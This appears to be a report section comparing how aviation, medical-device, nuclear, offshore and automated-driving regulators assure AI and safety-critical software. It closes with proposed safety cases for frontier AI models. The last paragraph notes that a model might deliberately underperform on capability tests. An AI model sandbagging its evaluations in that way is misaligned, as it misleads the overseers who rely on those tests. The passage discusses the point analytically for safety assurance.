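The developer first describes where and how the whole system will operate, which EASA calls the *operational domain*. The *operational design domain* is narrower and covers the conditions in which the machine-learning part must work. Carmakers use the second term for the whole vehicle, which causes some confusion. For the runway software, the operational domain might be daytime approaches to paved runways in visibility of at least five kilometres. The operational design domain would add details that matter to the network, such as the range of distances, camera angles, brightness and runway markings,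 and how common each value is.

An assessor can check the data against this description. If the description includes snow-covered runways and the training set has only 12 images of them, the data are incomplete. The developer can also use the description to determine when the system should warn the pilot or switch off because the aircraft has left the conditions covered by the evidence.

The rest of the process follows a W-shaped path. The developer:

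- sets requirements for the data, collects and labels them, and checks their quality;
- keeps separate data for training, for tuning and for the final test;
- trains the model and tests it on data that it has not seen;
- converts it for the aircraft's hardware and shows that the conversion has not made it worse;
- tests it again as part of the complete system.

The developer also records how it produced each version, so that an investigator can trace a bad answer back to the data and the training run. Engineers need explanations detailed enough to help them find errors, while pilots need explanations they can use in the time available.

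The objectives are clearer than the methods for meeting them. Werner and colleagues point out that EASA does not specify tools or processes for many of them, including how to derive the narrower domain from the operational domain. One objective is to set measurable limits on how badly a model may perform on new data, but the test data limits what a developer can promise statistically. If the runway software makes no mistakes on a million independent images, its true error rate could still be about three in a million, by the same calculation as before. A million frames from a few hundred landings would support a much weaker claim, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

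EASA will therefore at first approve only models trained on labelled examples before installation, and none at assurance level A or B, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. A developer cannot claim a lower level merely because the model is a small part of a larger system.

Alongside the assurance levels, EASA grades applications by what is left for people to do.

| Level | Relationship between people and the system | How this might apply to runway software |
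|---|---|---|
| 0 | It analyses information without direct contact with users or any link to decisions | It sorts landing videos for an archive |
| 1 | It assists a person | It highlights the runway on the pilot's display |
| 2 | It cooperates or collaborates with a person and may act under their oversight | It steers towards the runway while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | It operates with little or no human intervention in real time | It lands an aircraft that nobody is supervising |

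A system at a low level on this scale can still fail severely. If pilots in poor visibility rely on the highlighted runway, a false one could be very dangerous even though they are still flying the aircraft. The 737 MAX shows how much can depend on the assumption that a pilot will notice and correct an error. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators in September, EASA (2026) acknowledged that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested that authorities ask whether the person can realistically perform the expected role in both normal and abnormal operations.

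On 3 June 2026 the agency published a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules or knowledge), reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) and level 3 applications (EASA, 2026). At level 3, a person may be at a remote site or not present at all. Developers of level 3 systems can no longer count on a pilot to catch mistakes, so more of the safety evidence has to concern the software and its backups.

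Binding rules are further away. Article 108 of the AI Act amends EU aviation law so that future aviation rules must take the Act's main high-risk requirements into account, but the Act does not impose those requirements on aircraft directly. In November 2025 EASA responded with NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI that would cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for levels 1 and 2. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that EASA had not yet published its responses.

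### The joint standard, and how far it reaches

A regulation of this kind needs an industry standard that does for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software. EUROCAE and SAE International set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The draft uses the W-shaped path and learning assurance, then applies the existing software and hardware standards to the finished model.

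The standard's first issue is deliberately narrow. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation to the FAA on the seventh draft, it covers only supervised learning and models that do not adapt in service. It applies to aircraft and air traffic management, but developers can't use it if the hazard assessment produces an assurance level above C or the equivalent. It excludes information security and human factors, on which the committee is preparing separate reports.

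The limit at level C makes some statistical sense. Testing for a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 simulators running day and night could complete in about four months. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, the same simulators would need more than 3,000 years. The value of simulated hours depends on how accurate the simulator is, but at level C testing can at least provide direct evidence about the failure rate.

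Agreement has been slow. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was still working through those comments when EUROCAE opened its consultation that August. An earlier version of EUROCAE's web page gave a target publication date of 31 December 2025. By August the target had moved to June 2026, to follow a second ballot in March. The committee's current EUROCAE page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information, worked examples and a study of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

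Because of the delay, EASA may finish its rules before the industry has agreed on a way to meet them. EASA had raised this concern, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace. The European Commission is in much the same position with its AI Act standards.

The FAA instead objected that the draft emphasized the development process too much and evaluation of the finished model too little, a complaint similar to the old criticism of DO-178C. It expects developers to set requirements for measurable properties of the model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. They would then provide evidence that the installed system meets those requirements.

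The objection is stronger for machine learning than for ordinary software. A complete record of how a developer wrote a program helps an engineer understand it, but the same kind of record for a trained network may not explain how the network behaves on a new image. Assessors still need the process records even when they can test the finished model. If some of the test images were also in the training data, the results will look better than they should, and an assessor needs the records to check for this.

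### The US approach: case by case

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls for using existing safety requirements except where they prove inadequate, and for starting with low-risk applications. The FAA has not proposed a general rulebook for AI. The roadmap acknowledges that the industry lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI. It also separates "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed after installation, from "learning" AI, which changes in service and needs its own methods.

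The FAA's roadmap asks people to treat AI as an algorithm rather than a human. Software can perform autopilot functions but can't be a copilot, and its designer remains responsible for it. The FAA worries that a pilot who thinks of the software as a colleague may expect it to fail as a person would, when its failures could be quite different. EASA, by contrast, used the term "human-AI teaming" for level 2 in its 2024 concept paper.

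Collins Aerospace provided an early test of the case-by-case approach. It had developed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing power. Collins and the FAA chose it partly because the risk was low. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the function was at level D. Collins documented the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an *issue paper*, the FAA's usual way of settling a novel question in a particular project.

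Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, regard this as evidence that existing processes can accommodate machine learning. It does show that a regulator and a developer can agree on new kinds of evidence, but it provides little evidence about level A, because a poor altitude recommendation mostly wastes fuel and a pilot has plenty of time to reject it.

Researchers are studying the harder cases. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* works through a level A example using "Overarching Properties", in which the developer argues that the specified behaviour is right, that the system implements it, and that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm. The developer may choose the evidence, which avoids code-tracing rules that a neural network cannot meet. However, the assessor has fewer fixed objectives to rely on when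 judging whether the argument is good enough. Another US report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems (2026)*, examined run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches the system and can hand control to a simpler backup. It still recommended new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

The FAA had not turned its position into a general policy for public comment by late September 2026, when its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts. Developers therefore still negotiate with the agency project by project, which lets it learn from real systems but gives the next applicant little certainty. A bill in the U.S. Congress would require the FAA to publish a plan for improving the issue-paper process and for using industry standards as far as possible.

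In 2024 Urban Air Mobility News reported that the FAA wanted applicants to disclose their use of AI early, and that the agency would be directly involved in projects that use AI because they are novel. That would avoid one of the problems with MCAS, provided that manufacturers identify new functions as new and tell the FAA when those functions change.

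## Medical devices: risk classes, recognised standards and review before sale

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has authorised many AI products, while the FAA still decides on each use of machine learning separately. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries on 4 September 2026, about three-quarters of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

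US law requires "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective. Under FDA rules, a device is safe if its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks. It is effective if it produces clinically significant results in a significant portion of the patients it is meant for. A reviewer can't apply either definition directly to software. The device's risk class determines what kind of evidence the manufacturer must file, and technical standards and FDA guidance supply most of the detail.

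### Risk classes and routes to market

The United States sorts medical devices into three risk classes. Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, must meet general requirements such as labelling and registration, and most go on sale without a review. Class II devices may also have to meet *special controls*, which the FDA writes for each type of device separately. Class III is mainly for devices that sustain life or could do serious harm, such as pacemakers.

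| Route | Devices that use it | What the manufacturer must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly class II | The device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate |
| De Novo | New types of low or moderate risk, with no predicate | General and special controls are enough to make the device safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | Class III | Scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, that this device is itself safe and effective |

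A device is substantially equivalent if it has the same intended use as its predicate and works in the same way. A device that works differently can still qualify if it raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness and the data show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,195 clearances through this route, known as 510(k), among 1,247 listed AI devices, or 96 per cent.

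In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a real counterpart to the hypothetical retina software, through the De Novo route. It checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading them. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. It detected about 87 per cent of the patients with more than mild disease, against a target of 85 per cent, and correctly cleared about 90 per cent of the others. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate ran from about 82 to 91 per cent, so the true rate could have been below the target, and a stricter regulator might have refused the product on the same data.

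The authorisation also created a new class II device type with its own special controls. Any firm that wants to sell similar software must supply clinical data on its sensitivity and specificity, test it under the expected conditions of use, and show that users can operate it. The rule sets no pass mark, but because it covers a single use, it can specify the evidence much more exactly than the AI Act's Article 15 or the cross-sector standards being drafted to support it.

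The EU has four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and is class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A notified body must take part in assessing any device in class IIa or above before it is sold. The Medical Device Regulation sets out 23 "general safety and performance requirements", many of them as broad as those in the AI Act. Requirement 17, for example, covers the repeatability, reliability and performance of software.

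The manufacturer records which requirements on the list apply, how it met each one, which standards it used and which document contains the evidence. It must also explain why any other requirements don't apply. A reviewer who doubts the software's reliability can therefore go from requirement 17 to a particular test report.

All this applies only to products that legally count as medical devices. In January 2026 the FDA changed two guidance documents to exempt some wellness features and clinical decision-support tools from device regulation (MedTech Dive, 2026).

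### Three standards behind the file

ISO 14971 covers risk management. The manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates the probability and severity of the resulting harm, and compares each risk with criteria it set in advance. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer first tries to change the design, then adds protective measures, and relies on warnings last. It keeps updating the analysis once the product is in use.

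One hazard of the retina software is a missed case, which happened to seven patients in the test of 1,000. Suppose that one in ten such patients would lose some sight before the next screening. The risk is then 0.007 × 0.1 = 0.0007, or 0.7 patients per 1,000 screened. A firm that had set its limit at 0.5 per 1,000 would have to reduce this, perhaps by making the software reject blurred photographs. Under ISO 14971, the firm must set a limit but can choose the figure, and the same is true under the draft European AI standard on risk management. But when a regulator or notified body reviews the file before sale, it can challenge a lenient limit.

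IEC 62304 covers software development and maintenance. It grades software by the worst injury a failure could cause: none (A), a minor injury (B), or serious injury or death (C). Only class C requires a documented detailed design for every unit of the program. As in aviation, safeguards outside the software can lower its grade. The standard dates from 2006, with an amendment in 2015. It has no requirements for training data, so a developer could follow it closely and still train a neural network on patients unlike those the device is meant for.

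ISO 13485 covers the firm's quality management system, including its procedures for design, suppliers, complaints and corrections.

These standards have different legal effects in different places. In the United States, the FDA formally recognises ISO 14971 and IEC 62304, and a manufacturer can declare in its submission that it has followed them. ISO 13485 has a stronger status there because it is now part of the law. In the EU, following a cited standard can give a presumption of conformity with the Medical Device Regulation. The Commission updated the list in June 2026, with additions ranging from washer-disinfectors to breast implants, according to NSF's *EU Updates Harmonised Standards Under the MDR* (2026).

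### How a private standard became US law

On 2 February 2026, the FDA's Quality Management System Regulation replaced most of the agency's own quality rules for device manufacturers with a reference to the 2016 edition of ISO 13485 (FDA, *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, 2026). The rule also incorporates definitions from ISO 9000 (Jones Day, *FDA's Final Device Manufacturing Rule*, 2024). Manufacturers covered by the rule have to follow ISO 13485, whereas EN 18286 is still voluntary.

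The FDA regards the old and new requirements as substantially similar, so their content changed less than their legal form. An FDA spokesperson told RAPS, in *FDA issues QMSR final rule with 2-year transition*, that the new rule made risk management more explicit without adding to what firms had to do. However, inspectors can now see reports of internal audits and management reviews, which the old rules generally let manufacturers withhold.

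Making a private standard compulsory could give a standards committee control over US law. The FDA limited that control by naming one edition, so a revision by ISO has no legal effect until the agency amends its own rule. However, US law could fall behind if other countries adopt a newer edition. If the standard conflicts with the federal statute, the statute prevails. Anyone can read the incorporated standard free online, but a downloadable copy costs money.

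Complying with ISO 13485 does not get a product cleared, because the FDA generally does not check a firm's quality system when it reviews a 510(k) submission. Inspectors check it separately, and an ISO 13485 certificate does not exempt a firm from inspection.

### One principle, from a sentence to a submission

None of the three standards specifies what data a developer should use to train or test an AI model. In October 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's device regulator published *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*, a set of ten principles to address this and other gaps. They include using sound software engineering, keeping training and test data separate, testing how people and the AI perform together, and monitoring models in use. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where national regulators coordinate their rules, adopted its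 own version in January 2025. Al-Faruque and Mezher described the two sets as "practically identical" in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (2025).

The third principle is that developers should use data representative of the intended patients. IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) gives age, sex, ethnicity, location and medical condition as examples of characteristics that matter. It calls for a sample of "adequate size" but gives no number.

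The FDA's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), makes this principle much easier to check. It recommends that a submission include:

- the clinics that supplied the data, and when they collected it;
- the patients' age, sex, race, ethnicity, disease severity and other illnesses, where known, with an explanation of any gaps;
- the equipment that produced the images or measurements;
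- separate results for the relevant groups of patients;
- how the developer established the correct diagnosis, how many clinicians took part, and how much they disagreed;
- the controls that kept test data away from the people developing the model;
- a comparison with US patients and medical practice, if the test data came from abroad.

Test data and development data should generally come from different sites. According to the draft, three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate, but one is usually too few.

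This would reveal the retina software's problem with older patients. The software detected the disease in 15 of the 20 patients over 75 who had it, so its true sensitivity in that group could plausibly be anywhere from 51 to 91 per cent. A reviewer might ask for more data or limit the age range for which the firm may sell the product. The draft sets no maximum acceptable gap between groups, so the reviewer would still have to use these figures to judge whether the gap is acceptable.

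The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law. In April 2026, Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, made it sound stricter by saying, according to MedTech Dive, that developers are required to train all AI algorithms on data that reflects the intended patients. In practice, if a manufacturer omits the recommended data, the FDA may ask for more information.

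The document is still a draft. The FDA put the final version on its second-priority list for fiscal 2026 and moved it to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The FDA has finalised guidance on predetermined change control plans, which let manufacturers make certain later changes without a new submission. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), an April draft, links each of the ten principles to stages of a device's life.

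Generative AI makes a representative test harder to define. The retina software always receives a photograph and looks for one disease, but a medical chatbot might receive almost any question, worded in any way. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper that covers using benchmarks and clinical confirmation to evaluate such products before they reach patients. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the approach as "competency-based". By autumn the paper had drawn more than 500 comments, with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

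### How much clinical evidence is public

The share of AI devices with clinical testing depends on what counts as testing. Windecker and colleagues (2025) examined the public records of 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. They found a reported clinical performance study for 505 devices (56 per cent), a statement that there was none for 218, and no information for the other 180. Only 41 of the 505 had a prospective study, and 12 had a randomised trial. Data by sex were available for only 29 per cent of the 505, and data by age group for 23 per cent.

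In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for registered trials of every AI device authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a trial. Three of those trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Nine trials reported results for any subgroup, and three reported them by race or ethnicity.

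The paper's title overstates the result, because the researchers found trial registrations through links on the FDA's summary pages and would have missed any trial not linked there. Not every device needs a trial that counts deaths. For software that outlines an organ on a scan, evidence that the outline is accurate may be enough.

The missing subgroup results are harder to excuse, because developers can often break down results they already have. Manufacturers' confidential files are longer than the public summaries, so the FDA may have seen more than it published, but unpublished results don't help a hospital judge whether a product works for its own patients.

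### What recall studies found

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database. Sixty devices (6.3 per cent) had a total of 182 recall events, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43 per cent of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. After adjusting for company type, medical specialty and clearance year, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

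A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), gives weaker support for that link. It used the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues and followed them until August 2024.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

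The threefold difference shrank once the researchers allowed for other features of the devices. For a typical device with no safety reports, they estimated a 3.7 per cent chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9 per cent if it had none, with wide, overlapping ranges. Their headline finding was that missing information about studies raised the recall rate by 39 per cent, with a 95 per cent credible interval from a 16 per cent reduction to a 252 per cent increase. The data are therefore also compatible with no effect.

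Products that combined software with hardware had more than four times the recall rate of software alone. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety, because somebody has to notice a fault first. Software that misses more cases in one group of patients may do so for years without a recall. Ren and colleagues found that the most common problem among the recalled devices was that people had not used the product as the manufacturer expected. A test on stored images would not reveal that, which is a reason to test the software together with its users.

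### Can weak evidence pass from one device to the next?

Under the 510(k) route, each cleared device can serve as the predicate, or point of comparison, for another. Suppose the first device detects 90 per cent of ill patients, and reviewers accept a successor as equivalent if it is no more than three percentage points worse. The fourth successor could detect only 78 per cent, although every successor passed its comparison. The first device in such a chain can also have little clinical evidence behind it.

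Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that gaps in evidence spread in this way but did not trace any chains. Muehlematter and colleagues (2023) traced them for AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of these devices descended from devices that did not use AI, and in radiology the software's task often changed along the chain. Kadakia and colleagues (2023) studied devices of all kinds and found that a device was about six times as likely to undergo the most serious type of recall if its predicates had undergone one. This suggests that faults can persist along a chain, but it doesn't show how often that happens with AI.

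The FDA says clearance involves more than a comparison on paper. AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* quotes the agency as saying that listed devices have undergone "a focused review" of safety and effectiveness, including whether the study population was diverse enough. The draft guidance allows an AI device to have a predicate without AI only if the new device raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. In 2023 the FDA proposed advice on choosing better predicates, including avoiding those with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. The agency's plans for fiscal 2026 still listed that advice as "under construction."

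Special controls can stop the evidence from getting weaker. The FDA cleared EyeArt, another retina product, in 2020 by comparison with IDx-DR, but the developer still had to supply its own clinical data because the rule for that device type required them. For device types without such a rule, much more depends on what the individual reviewer asks for. The 510(k) route can therefore still pass on weak evidence, and the public summaries often contain too little for outsiders to tell when it does.

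### Fitting the AI Act to Europe's device rules

An AI medical device is high-risk under the EU's AI Act if device law requires a notified body to assess it, as it does for most diagnostic software. The manufacturer can prepare a single technical file for both laws and add the Act's requirements to its existing quality management system. The notified body checks compliance with the Act as part of the device assessment. In June 2025 the EU's groups of device and AI authorities issued joint guidance on applying the two laws together.

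ISO 14971 suits this arrangement better than ISO/IEC 42001 would, since it defines risk as the Act does. But it mainly covers injury to health, while the Act also covers fundamental rights. If the retina software wrongly flagged healthy patients from one ethnic group twice as often as other healthy patients, the medical harm might be small, since most would lose only an afternoon at a clinic. The Act would still require the manufacturer to examine its data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination. It also requires automatic logs and human oversight.

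These requirements will not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the Commission proposed treating devices much as the Act treats aircraft. The Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply to devices directly, but the Commission would take them into account when it wrote more detailed device rules. This would spare manufacturers some duplication. Until the Commission wrote those rules, however, AI devices would depend on a regulation that has no specific requirements for training data.

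## Safety cases in nuclear power, offshore oil and automated driving

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The operator of an oil platform in British waters must reduce the risk of a major accident as far as is reasonably practicable, and use a safety case to persuade the regulator that it has done so. The operator starts from that goal, whereas a firm that wants to sell retina software in the United States can look up what kinds of evidence to submit. British nuclear sites also need a safety case. In June 2026 a United Nations (UN) forum adopted the approach for automated driving, and researchers have proposed it for the most capable AI models.

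### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, believed that gas leaked when night staff tried to restart a pump without knowing that a safety valve was missing, according to Hansard (1990), the record of British parliamentary debates.

The Department of Energy, which then regulated the platforms, relied on narrow, detailed requirements. According to The Independent, Cullen thought its approach had held back offshore safety by "many years". Under such rules, an operator can pass every inspection without working out how a fire in one part of the platform would affect the rest.

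Cullen's report, published in November 1990, made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all (Barrell, 1992). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general regulator of workplace safety, took over responsibility for offshore safety. Regulations that took effect in May 1993 required operators to submit a safety case for every installation, describing how they managed safety and what they had done about major hazards. After 30 November 1995, nobody could legally run an installation unless HSE had accepted its safety case.

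By March 1995, HSE's assessors had sent operators 13 notes about problems that would block acceptance of their safety cases and 575 about problems that might, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). In a sample of these notes, almost 45 per cent concerned engineering and 40 per cent the analysis of hazards. Operators' responses included installing new equipment and improving the fire protection of escape routes.

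Some managers feared that supporting regulations and codes of practice would bring back detailed prescription. Woolfson, a critic of the industry, argued instead that companies dismissed any specific target as "old-fashioned" and used the idea of goal-setting to keep wide discretion.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A *claim* is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the shuttle stops in time for pedestrians". *Evidence* is a record that bears on the claim, such as a test result. The *argument* is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim. The safety case as a whole must be compelling, comprehensible and valid, according to the definition in the Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare*.

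Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle between a station and a hospital, in daylight, at up to 25 kilometres per hour. The top claim in its safety case is that the shuttle is acceptably safe on this route in these conditions. The company divides this into claims about pedestrians, other traffic, passengers, breakdowns and hacking. The pedestrian claim is that the shuttle stops before reaching a pedestrian who walks into its path, and four smaller claims support it.

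| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The shuttle detects a pedestrian at least 12 metres away if nothing blocks its view | 500 track tests with moving dummies and no late detections |
| It can stop within 12 metres from full speed on a wet road | Brake tests in which it needed 11.7 metres |
| It slows to 10 kilometres per hour where parked vehicles could hide someone | A survey of the route and speed records from 2,000 kilometres of driving |
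| The tests match conditions on the route | Weather records and video of how people cross the road there |

The argument is that a vehicle which detects people 12 metres away and needs 11.7 metres to stop will stop in time. Where it can't detect people that far away, it drives slowly enough to stop within about 2.5 metres. It could still hit someone who steps out from behind a van one metre ahead, and a complete safety case would record this remaining risk and estimate its size.

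An assessor can check each step of the argument. Five hundred tests without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6 per cent, by the calculation that applies to aviation software. Worn brakes could also use up the 30-centimetre margin. Neither weakness would be obvious from a folder of test reports with no argument connecting them.

### "As low as reasonably practicable"

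British operators must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed by a rockfall. An operator may leave out a safety measure only if the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sorts risks into three bands. It normally regards a risk as unacceptable, whatever the benefits, if the yearly chance of death is above about 1 in 1,000 for a worker or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. Below about 1 in a million, it generally does not press for further measures. In between, the operator has to show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Inspectors first check whether the operator follows established good practice, which is enough to show this for most familiar hazards.

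For an unfamiliar hazard, the operator may have to compare costs and benefits. Suppose an extra radar for the shuttle fleet would cost £200,000 and prevent 0.05 deaths on average over ten years. If preventing one death is worth £2 million, the radar's benefit is £100,000. The radar would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but under ALARP a cost of twice the benefit may well not be grossly disproportionate, so the operator would probably have to fit it. The operator probably wouldn't have to if the radar cost £2 million. HSE has set no fixed ratio, but it expects operators to spend proportionately more where the risk is high.

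The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes Safety Assessment Principles, which its inspectors use to assess safety cases. They include numerical targets with two levels each. For any one person outside the site, the upper level is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of being killed by an accident there, and the lower level is 1 in a million. New plants should at least meet the upper level. Once a plant is below the lower level, inspectors usually stop asking for improvements, although the operator must still make any that are reasonably practicable.

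The principles bind inspectors more than operators. An operator may use a different method of analysis if it can convince ONR that the result is as good. But it has less freedom to decide how much risk is tolerable than the hiring software firm had to choose its five-point gap, because ONR has published the figures its inspectors will use.

Machine learning makes such figures harder to reach. In September 2024, ONR and its counterparts in Canada and the United States published joint considerations for AI in nuclear applications. They suggested judging an AI system by how serious its failure would be and how much autonomy it has, and designing the plant so that other systems keep it safe if the AI is wrong. A safety case can then rest mainly on equipment that engineers already know how to assess. For example, if software flags possible cracks in photographs of a pipe and a qualified inspector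 still examines every photograph, the operator doesn't have to prove that the software finds every crack.

### Automated vehicles

Driverless cars have no such inspector. The US standards organisation UL published a safety-case standard for autonomous vehicles, UL 4600, in 2020. It lists topics for the developer to address in its case, with examples and common pitfalls, but sets no pass mark for driving and prescribes no particular test. Some topics are mandatory, and the developer may leave out others if it explains why. With a list on pedestrians, the shuttle's engineers might think of wheelchair users, crouching children and people in costumes, none of whom the track dummies resembled.

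UL 4600 also calls for an independent assessment and for *safety performance indicators*, measurements taken in service that would show if a claim is false. The shuttle company could count how often its vehicles first detect a pedestrian less than 12 metres away with nothing blocking the view. Under the safety case, this should almost never happen, so a handful of such events in the first month would be a reason to reopen the case.

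The standard is voluntary, but the UN rules on automated driving, adopted on 24 June 2026, have more legal force in some countries. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes two versions of the rules. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places where an authority approves vehicles before sale, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, and it binds countries that apply it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for countries such as the United States, China and Canada, which each decide whether to write it into law. The rules start in January 2027, according to the Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

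Both versions cover systems that do all the driving within defined conditions, including those that may ask a person to take over. The manufacturer must submit a safety case showing that the system presents no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Most of the driving requirements are broad. For example, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, quotes the requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The draft had no numerical performance thresholds. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum in March that the rules relied less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the safety case, safety management and monitoring in service.

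The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life, according to UN News (2026). An assessor reading the shuttle's safety case would ask whether 500 dummies are enough, while an auditor would ask who has to approve a change of camera supplier and whether engineers hear about a near miss on the road. A firm with excellent procedures could still make a poor argument about pedestrians, and one whose argument is sound today may have no way to keep it sound.

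Authorities may also examine the manufacturer's test tools. A simulator that makes every pedestrian easy to see could record millions of successful trips without providing useful evidence. The manufacturer must therefore show that its simulations are credible, and Sidley notes that authorities may demand demonstrations or more tests. A clause reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* requires the manufacturer to explain in its safety case how it chose test scenarios to cover reasonably foreseeable situations. Once the vehicle is in use, the manufacturer must report critical events promptly and submit safety data every year.

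The comparison with a human driver leaves a lot to interpretation. In May the UK proposed guidance that would have manufacturers explain how they determine that level of safety (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). They could compare the system with a model of a reference driver or specify how a careful driver behaves. A reference driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react is much easier to outperform than one who takes 0.75 seconds. The guidance was still unfinished when the UN forum adopted the rules in June, and in August Sandhu and colleagues expected it later in the year.

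This is more worrying because countries that apply Regulation No. 185 recognise one another's approvals. If one authority accepts the slow reference driver, the vehicle can go on sale in countries whose own experts would have refused it. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the paragraph on competence would also apply to authorities that receive approvals. The UK's representative replied that it would apply only to those that grant them. A manufacturer could therefore look for a lenient authority, though a common guidance document would make that harder.

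China will base its mandatory national standards on the UN text but add more specific technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs reports that China published the main standard on 30 July and that new vehicle types must comply from July 2027. The approach fits existing US law badly, because federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, and manufacturers certify their own compliance, so no authority reviews a safety argument before sale. Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not write the UN text into its regulations. However, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, asked for views on how the text could relate to future domestic action in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

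### Safety cases for frontier models

Some researchers want developers of frontier AI models to submit safety cases before training or releasing them. Clymer and colleagues (2024) distinguished four arguments a developer could make: that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried (*inability*), that safeguards would stop it from causing one (*control*), that it could do harm but would reliably choose not to (*trustworthiness*), or that AI advisers with a good record judge it safe (*deference*).

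An inability argument about cyberattacks would begin by listing the ways a model could help an attacker. The developer would choose tasks to represent each one, such as finding a flaw in a copy of a real company's network, and show that the model fails them even with good tools and skilled users. Every step needs its own support, because the list of attacks may be incomplete, the tasks may be harder or easier than real attacks, and the testers may not have brought out the model's full abilities. The model might also deliberately underperform on the tests.

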